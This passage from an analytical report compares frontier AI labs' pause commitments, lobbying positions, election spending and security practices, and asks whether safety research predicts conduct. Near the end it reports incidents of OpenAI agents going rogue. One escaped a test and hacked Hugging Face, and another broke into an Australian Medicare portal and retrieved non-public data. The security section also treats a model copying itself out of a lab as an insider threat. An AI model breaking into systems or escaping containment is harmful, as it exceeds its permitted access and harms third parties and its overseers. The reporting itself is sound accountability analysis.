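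Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They too disliked the change at first, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they would rather it say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models. However, they think it could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and they note that it mostly evaluates its own work.

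Anthropic has met some of the new, smaller goals. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had planned and finished an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is easier than completing one, so this is only mild evidence of reliability. The company also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but any company has that freedom, and the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. By July the policy was at version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Most of these revisions were small, and one gave the company's trust more power over outside review.

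Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment before the situation it was meant for had arisen, so the company never broke it. A strict record of kept and broken promises would leave it out, but a record meant for prediction should include it. An outsider wants to know what a lab will do when a promise becomes hard to keep, and here the lab changed the promise. The promise also didn't tie Anthropic's hands in CSET's sense, because losing some people's trust wasn't enough to make the company keep it.

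### The other labs' promises to pause

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also promised to stop under some conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) barred it from further developing a model whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards, and from deploying one whose risk remained above "medium". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) was looser from the start. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), Meta promised to stop developing a model it judged to pose a critical risk.

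| Company | Original promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause or delay if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: delay only if clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no further development above "high" risk | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
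| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put work on hold or take other steps | February 2025: following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that poses a critical risk | By June 2026: weakened or dropped, according to the Future of Life Institute |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave much the same reason as Anthropic. Google DeepMind argued that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. Before using its exception, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

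Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own. That may happen, but two of them, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had already made their promises conditional a year earlier, in February and April 2025. Anthropic had broadened its own exception in October 2024. Each company could then cite the others' conduct as a reason to weaken its own promise, and promises that depend on each other in this way provide little protection.

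### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same month that it dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic kept to another of its limits despite serious consequences for the company. It had asked the Pentagon for assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and it refused to drop these restrictions even though the government would not accept any.

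President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as Nolan reported, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, which is small compared with its revenue. The designation was probably a greater threat than losing the contract, because it could also discourage defence contractors from using Anthropic's models.

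Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. According to The Next Web, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

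The refusal looks like a costly signal, since Anthropic kept refusing after the penalties became clear. The company may also have gained from refusing, because many customers and recruits dislike AI-controlled weapons, but it could hardly have counted on gaining more than it lost.

Anthropic had less to lose by refusing the Pentagon than by keeping its pause commitment. The refusal put one group of customers at risk while the rest of the business kept growing, whereas a pause in a close race could push Anthropic out of the group of leading labs. Both decisions are consistent with a company that makes real sacrifices for its principles up to some limit. They are also consistent with leaders who sincerely believe that staying at the frontier is the safest course, and who would have dropped the pause commitment even if keeping it had put little at risk. Outsiders can't tell from two decisions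 which explanation is right, and either way they can't assume that a lab that kept one promise will keep another that requires a larger sacrifice.

### Whether promises moved with research output

Among the four labs, growth in safety research output did not predict how firmly a lab kept its promises. Anthropic's yearly count of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while it widened the exceptions to its commitments, and it dropped the pause commitment in early 2026. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's counts both fell in 2025, when they made their promises conditional, but OpenAI's had risen sharply in the year it disbanded the Superalignment team. Meta's count also fell in 2025, but that was the year it made its promise to stop.

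All four labs loosened their promises, while their safety research output moved in different directions. A shared pressure explains the loosening better than anything in their research programmes, and Anthropic, in its own account, names two candidates, competition and a political climate hostile to regulation. The labs' models were also becoming more capable, which brought them closer to the thresholds and made the promises more likely to require sacrifices.

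Comparisons between labs give more support to the idea that safety research predicts safety conduct. The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is a good test because seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed it, including three with no counted papers. It is fairer than counting withdrawn pause commitments, since a lab that never promised to pause has nothing to withdraw. By June 2026, all four signatories with papers had kept the Seoul pledge. Of the three without, xAI had kept it, while Mistral and Z.ai had not.

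If the five of seven companies that kept the pledge had been chosen at random, they would have included all four with papers one time in seven. The pattern is consistent with a real link but is weak evidence for one. The evidence is also partly circular, because a safety framework is itself safety research output, and a lab that already publishes a lot about safety will find it easy to publish one more document.

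## Lobbying and political spending

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made their promises to pause depend partly on what competitors do. A law binding every large developer would make those promises easier to keep, so a lab that wanted to keep its promise would have a reason to support regulation.

Five measures account for most of the leading labs' public positions:

- SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train test them for catastrophic abilities, follow a written safety plan and undergo audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
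- SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a narrower California law that relies mainly on disclosure.
- New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties for large developers. Legislators first passed it with an audit requirement, which later negotiations removed.
- Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).
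- Federal preemption would override state AI laws, with or without a national standard to replace them.

### Coding the positions

To compare the companies, this section scores support for a bill as 1, neutrality as 0 and opposition as −1. A company supports a bill if it asked in its own name, before the governor decided, for the bill to become law. It opposes a bill if it asked in its own name for legislators or the governor to reject it. Anything else is neutral, including silence and requests for changes. Opposing preemption counts as support for regulation because preemption would remove state rules. Positions that a company took only through trade associations go into a separate total, where an association's "oppose unless amended" counts as opposition.

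| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Neutral | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| SB 53 | Support | Neutral | Neutral; associations opposed | Neutral; associations opposed |
| RAISE Act | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral; associations opposed | Neutral; associations opposed |
| SB 315 | Support | Support | Neutral; associations opposed | Neutral; associations opposed |
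| Federal preemption | Against it | For it | For it | For it |
| Total in own name | 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Total with associations | 3 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 |

Most of the entries come from the Future of Life Institute's record of the companies' policy work, checked against the companies' own letters where they exist. Several of the entries are debatable.

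Anthropic at first offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. After they adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It added that it wasn't certain of this, and it didn't ask him to sign the bill. Coding this as support would raise Anthropic's total to 4. The Institute lists no position on the RAISE Act for Anthropic or OpenAI, although The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has backed New York's version. Counting that would raise OpenAI's total to 0. Neither change would affect the order of the companies.

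Google's entry on preemption matters more. In 2025 the company asked for federal leadership on development standards and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. This is a milder position than asking Congress to override state rules.

### OpenAI's position on SB 53

The Future of Life Institute contradicts itself on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. It lists "no public stance" for OpenAI in its evidence for reviewers, but elsewhere reports that reviewers criticised the company for opposing the bill.

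OpenAI's own documents mostly support the first version. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom in August 2025, a month before the final vote. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) did not mention SB 53 but asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. When OpenAI (2025) published the letter, it warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

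This request would have changed the bill a great deal. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already committed to working with the federal government on testing, so it would probably have qualified by either route. Because the code requires companies to publish so little, OpenAI could have avoided much of the public disclosure that was SB 53's main purpose.

"Neutral" is the correct code under the rule because OpenAI never asked legislators to reject the bill, but it is generous. Coding OpenAI as an opponent would give it the same score as Google and Meta, −2. OpenAI later said it supported SB 53, but it withheld that support until Newsom had signed the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, called the claim "a little funny", according to The Next Web.

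### Google is still the exception

Anthropic ranks as the friendliest to regulation, OpenAI second, and Google and Meta tie for last, based on positions the labs took in their own names. The rank correlation with the number of safety papers each lab has published is 0.63. A correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in four, so this is very weak evidence that labs with more safety papers are friendlier to regulation.

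Google is the reason the correlation isn't higher. It has the second-most papers but ties for last with Meta, which has fewer than a quarter as many. Leaving out trade associations doesn't change the tie, but it makes the evidence against Google much weaker. In its own name, Google opposed only one of the four state bills, and OpenAI opposed the same one. Google's total then differs from OpenAI's only because OpenAI endorsed SB 315. If Google's comments on preemption count as neutral, Google ties with OpenAI and the correlation rises to 0.95.

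Google's record therefore looks much worse if the associations' lobbying is counted. In 2024 Google and Meta fought SB 1047 openly. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups also asked Newsom to veto it. On the three later bills, Google and Meta left the opposition to associations. One of these, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which includes both companies as members, asked for changes to SB 53 and opposed SB 315.

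The Markup (2025) reported that Google used the same method on a California privacy bill, AB 566, taking no public position while paying groups such as the Chamber of Commerce to influence the outcome. Google also disclosed spending nearly $700,000 that year on lobbying state leaders about AB 566 and other bills. Its silence on AI bills is therefore not good evidence that it is neutral. However, associations have many members, and no public document shows that Google asked any association to oppose SB 315. The Institute also lists associations' positions only for Google and Meta, so the totals for Anthropic and OpenAI could be incomplete.

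Google's record fits decoupling better than it fits a common cause. Google DeepMind's researchers publish on catastrophic risk, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed his own ideas for governing AI in July 2026, but neither he nor the researchers run Google's lobbying. xAI shows the opposite mismatch. It has no counted papers, but Elon Musk, posting as an individual, publicly supported SB 1047, the most demanding of the three California and New York bills, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

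OpenAI also became more supportive of state regulation without a matching change in its safety research. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, stayed neutral on SB 53 in 2025 and supported SB 315 in 2026, while its yearly output of safety papers dipped and then recovered.

### When public messages and lobbying differed

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged US senators to require licences and outside audits for powerful AI. The same year, according to TIME reporting cited by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. It argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses.

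The two positions are consistent if Altman wanted licences only for models much more powerful than GPT-4. Google and Meta also lobbied against strict European rules for general-purpose models, so OpenAI's request was ordinary for the industry. But senators who heard Altman ask for regulation would have had no reason to guess that OpenAI was asking another government for less of it. By 2025 OpenAI's public message had moved closer to its lobbying, and Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

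OpenAI changed its position on AI legislation in Illinois within weeks. In spring 2026 it backed SB 3444, which would have shielded AI companies from liability for some catastrophic harms. In April, experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill took a markedly weak approach to liability and was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have held developers liable, including for serious harm to children. Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315.

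A company following many bills in many states could make an oversight, but that explanation is awkward because protection from liability was central to SB 3444. OpenAI ended up supporting a stronger bill than the one it started with, which is better than defending its first choice. Still, the episode suggests that an early endorsement from OpenAI does little to predict its final position.

Anthropic was more consistent in Illinois. It says it was the first lab to support SB 315, and Capitol News Illinois reports that it also supported HB 4705, a stricter bill that added child-protection duties for chatbots. SB 315 came out of negotiations among the interested groups, and both labs testified for it.

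OpenAI's dispute with Encode raises a separate concern that the company put legal pressure on people who disagreed with it about regulation. During its litigation with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Calvin said the demands covered Encode's communications about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the case by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding Encode.

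Kwon's reply plausibly explains why OpenAI asked about Musk's money, but it is a weaker explanation for asking about SB 53, which was not at issue in the lawsuit. OpenAI may have suspected that Musk was behind support for the bill, since he was a competitor and an opponent in court. Even so, a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and other groups would notice that criticising OpenAI can be expensive. The subpoenas therefore count against OpenAI's conduct even if a court would consider them legitimate.

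### Could the opposition be honest disagreement?

Opposition to SB 1047 alone is poor evidence that a lab doesn't care about safety, because a company can oppose a safety bill it thinks would do harm. Many people without an AI product to protect also disliked the bill, and experts were divided. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation", while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. After legislators amended the bill in August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

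A better test is whether a company's objections were specific and whether it changed its position when legislators addressed them. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote letters about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, so their responses are easy to compare. Anthropic discussed individual provisions, welcoming mandatory safety plans and a rule against misleading the public about them. It was concerned about how a state agency would shape the audits and about the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred.

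OpenAI (2024) wrote mostly about who should regulate. It supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued that national security belongs to the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. It named federal bills it supported, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute legal backing. Its objection to states regulating frontier models may well have been sincere, but no amendment to a state bill could resolve it, whereas an amendment can fix a badly designed audit.

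SB 53 then left out much of what companies had complained about. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their input, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025). California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes legislators made to SB 53 itself to answer its opponents. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies withhold their assessments of internally used models from the public.

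None of the three companies that had opposed SB 1047 endorsed the result, though none openly fought it either. Honest disagreement about SB 1047's design would roughly explain why their opposition ended, but not why they didn't support a law that mostly required disclosures they had already promised in some form, or why the associations kept asking for changes. The committee did note that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

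OpenAI also softened its objection to state regulation. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois and called the approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that add up to a national standard. He still wanted Congress to act and still warned of a patchwork. Congress's inaction can't fully explain the change, because Congress had not passed a national standard in 2024 or 2025 either. Another likely reason is that state laws had become hard to stop. Attempts to impose a ten-year federal moratorium on them had failed repeatedly by 2026, and helping to write similar laws in several states was a practical alternative.

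Support for a bill needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the September amendments narrowed it. Its earlier changes to SB 1047 also weakened that bill, by removing a proposed regulator and limiting enforcement before harm occurs. In the 2024 letter, Anthropic called the bill's whistleblower protections "overly expansive" and open to abuse. These criticisms may have been sensible, and they helped produce a bill that Anthropic could almost support, but they also show that the lab friendliest to regulation bargained for lighter duties.

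### Does supporting regulation pay?

Critics of the labs also make the opposite charge, that companies support regulation because it hurts their competitors. Fortune (2026) reported this suspicion in August, after OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has argued that large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that lock out smaller rivals.

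When it comes to start-ups, the bills' texts don't support that charge well. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts them from its main duties. SB 1047 had its own threshold, and Anthropic pointed out that the bill would affect companies like itself while largely exempting smaller ones. A start-up might still suffer indirectly if a large developer stopped releasing open models for fear of liability, which was one of Meta's objections to SB 1047. That risk is much smaller under SB 53 because it mostly concerns disclosure.

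The charge is stronger when the rivals are other large labs. A company that already publishes a safety framework and long system cards can comply with a disclosure law with little extra work. Under SB 53, a developer can even meet the transparency report requirement by including the information in a system card. A large rival that publishes little has to write these documents from scratch. Anthropic complained in 2024 that some companies had no safety plans and others had vague ones, so it knew the burden would fall unevenly.

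A lab whose leaders cared only about profit could therefore still publish heavily and support disclosure laws. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with concern about safety, but Anthropic gave up little by supporting it, and even the maximum penalty of $1 million would be trivial for a company of its size. Support for SB 315 is better evidence because that bill requires an outside audit, which might find faults that a company's own report leaves out. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress all opposed the audit requirement as premature. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the requirement despite this opposition.

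OpenAI's request in August 2026 is harder to classify. Models that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems without triggering any duty under SB 53, and OpenAI then asked California to make developers monitor models for such conduct during training and evaluation. The proposal would have bound OpenAI as well as its competitors, and Calvin welcomed it despite his complaints about the company's history. But the proposal was narrow, and it let OpenAI appear responsible while advertising its models' capabilities. OpenAI didn't say whether it would do the monitoring without a legal requirement.

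Forkast (2026) reported that OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September, including one on independent risk assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. These endorsements make it harder to dismiss the August request as a single public-relations exercise. But the more supportive record is still short, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, observed that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

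### Money for elections

Companies and their executives have also spent money to elect legislators who share their views. They mostly use super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest network on the industry's side is Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network supports candidates of both parties who favour light national rules. The Future of Life Institute says the network's targets include pre-release safety testing and liability requirements. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker based partly on federal filings, puts Brockman's contribution at $25 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz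 Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) also lists Brockman and his wife, Anna, among the donors.

Lehane says that OpenAI doesn't directly fund any super PACs, and the published figures are consistent with that. Executives may also spend their own money as they like, so Brockman's donations should not count as OpenAI's conduct in the same way as a company letter. They are still relevant because he helps run the company, and his $25 million supports a network that opposes some of the kinds of rules OpenAI says it wants.

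Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and is tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The donation is easier to attribute to a lab than Brockman's because it came from the company itself. It was a small financial sacrifice, equal to about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The political risk was probably more significant, since the donation openly set Anthropic against a well-funded network whose aims were close to the White House's.

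Meta set up its own political groups. The tracker lists two active ones, in Texas and Illinois, which had spent a total of $1.9 million, and two dormant ones with $45 million and $20 million. Meta's willingness to campaign through groups it controls fits its low place in the table, although the sums don't show what it asked candidates to do.

The most expensive contest between the two sides was a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups favouring AI safety, including Public First Action, had spent $19 million supporting him, and that Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take cues from either side.

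The safety groups did better in the November general election, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well, though AI seemed to have decided few races. It also thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. A federal bill would test the labs' positions better than the state bills did, because OpenAI, Google and Meta could no longer object that regulation should be federal.

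## Security practices and the reporting of incidents

Most of a lab's security is hidden from the public, unlike its letters about legislation. This makes security the best test of why a lab publishes safety research, but outsiders have to judge that security from companies' own statements and known incidents.

### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are the most important asset to protect, because a thief who copies them gets nearly everything the lab paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief also escapes the lab's monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and pass it on.

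A lab also has to protect its users' conversations and payment details, and models it has not released, sometimes because it considers them too dangerous. Its research know-how is harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some of it could leak in a brief conversation.

Labs now have to contain their own AI agents as well as keep out intruders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat. Many of the defences against foreign spies would also work against such a model, but the standard's first draft includes none designed specifically for it.

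### The five security levels

Most discussions of lab security use a scale from RAND's 2024 study, which defines each level by the attackers a system should probably withstand.

| Level | Should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack many targets at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making only a moderate effort |
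| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of operations with the largest budgets and best tools |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

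Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. A lab can't make up for a weakness in one place with strength in another, because a thief needs only one route. For example, a thief could steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server, however well the lab protected its other copies.

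One of the SL4 measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which relies on the weights being large. Suppose they take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second (both figures are invented). Copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. At one gigabyte per second, it would take 33 minutes.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. They plan for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The contributors they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former CISO of Google DeepMind. The three labs that publish the most safety research therefore all have some connection to the project, although giving advice costs far less than rebuilding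 data centres.

### Where the labs stand

No lab has published an independently verified security level. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker notes that the labs' levels are not publicly stated anywhere. An undated summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most labs at SL2 or SL3, but this is a rough guess about the industry and no company was measured individually.

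The companies' own statements are hard to compare:

- Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place. They target roughly the same attackers as SL3, with an important exception for some insiders.
- Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends security in line with SL2 for a model that could help make biological weapons, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. These are targets and don't show what the company has achieved.
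- OpenAI's framework lists the kinds of security control that its high-risk models need, but doesn't give a RAND level.
- xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. If true, this would put xAI somewhere near SL3.

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models, so they have no reason to guard those weights against theft. They still have user data and unreleased models to protect.

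xAI, with no counted safety papers, makes about as strong a claim as Anthropic, with 46. If the SL2-to-SL3 estimate is right, there may also be little variation for research output to predict. A scale on which most companies fall at one of two neighbouring levels can't rank nine of them.

Ratings don't fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, so it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A lab can be very good at testing whether its model could hack a bank and still have poor security itself. The White House scores cover weight security, but they depend on what companies chose to publish.

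Some of the secrecy is legitimate. A detailed account of a lab's defences would help attackers, and RAND accepts that companies hold security information they can't responsibly share. A lab's silence is therefore consistent with either strong or weak security. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors inspect the confidential details and publish only their conclusions, as financial auditors do. It sets out four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the company. The top two are not yet feasible, and the study describes the lowest as the best current practice.

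### Anthropic's change to its own standard

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that standard. The earlier version included employees among the attackers the company should be able to stop. The new version covered only "basic insider risk", meaning insiders without access to the systems that process model weights, and excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a foreign state.

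The amended standard excluded the insiders who could most easily steal the weights. RAND's SL3 has no such exception, so the amended standard was weaker than SL3 on this point. Experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because stopping an employee whose job requires access to the weights is very difficult, and a standard the company can meet may be more useful than one it can't. The company also said it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise sensitive access and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Those controls make insider theft harder, even though the company no longer promises in its standard to prevent it.

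The timing is harder to defend. If the old wording was unrealistic, Anthropic had months to correct it. Changing it eight days before the standard first applied suggests that the company couldn't meet the requirement in time. Anthropic announced the change in its public changelog, so the episode doesn't suggest concealment. The change came in 2025, the year Anthropic published the most safety papers, so a productive research programme didn't prevent the company from weakening its security requirements.

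### Breaches and leaks

In OpenAI's best-known breach, which The New York Times reported in July 2024, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that no customer or partner data was involved and that the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, warned the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign spies.

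OpenAI promptly disclosed another incident that spring. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI took the service offline and published an account four days later. Users had noticed the bug, and privacy laws often require companies to report exposed personal data, whereas no outsider knew about the stolen designs. The difference in disclosure fits the safetywashing prediction that a lab behaves best where others can see, but it also fits a company simply following the law. Either way, OpenAI's prompt reporting of the bug would have been a poor predictor of how it handled the theft.

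Google's main known security incident involved an insider. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google helped with the investigation, but the public learned of the theft from the indictment.

By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. One was Meta's LLaMA, which somebody posted online after Meta shared it with selected researchers in 2023. The other was a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both companies were giving away other models at the time, so these leaks probably did less harm than the theft of a closed model would.

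Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material several times in spring 2026. Fortune reported on 26 March that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly accessible data store, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a powerful unreleased model. Anthropic blamed human error and closed off public access after Fortune contacted it. Days later it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. It again blamed human error and said no customer data was involved.

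In a third, more worrying report, Bloomberg said in April that a few unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos itself, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. None of the three reports involved stolen weights, but someone who uses a dangerous model without permission can do some of the same harm as someone who steals it.

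xAI and DeepSeek, neither of which has any counted safety papers, had basic lapses in 2025. Krebs on Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an xAI employee had posted a private key online that gave access to dozens of models, some of them unreleased. The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. In July the site reported a second leaked xAI key, this time from a US government employee. At DeepSeek, the security firm Wiz found an open database in January 2025 with more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it quickly after Wiz got in touch.

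xAI's slow response was a separate failure from the leak itself. Any company can have an employee who posts a key by mistake, but leaving the key active for two months after a warning suggests a problem with the organisation. DeepSeek's mistake exposed ordinary users, which was arguably worse, and its response was much better. A simple count of incidents would miss this difference.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

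OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 involved its own agents rather than hackers. In July the company revealed that an agent had gone rogue during a test, reached the open internet and hacked a prominent startup, according to the Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*. The startup was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then searched its past training and testing for similar cases.

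OpenAI started publishing reports of its safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the first batch on 16 September, along with a new internal process for raising safety issues. These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

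The case that caused the most trouble was in Australia, and it has an unusually complete timeline because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the main dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
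| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 19 September | Word has reached the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 92 |

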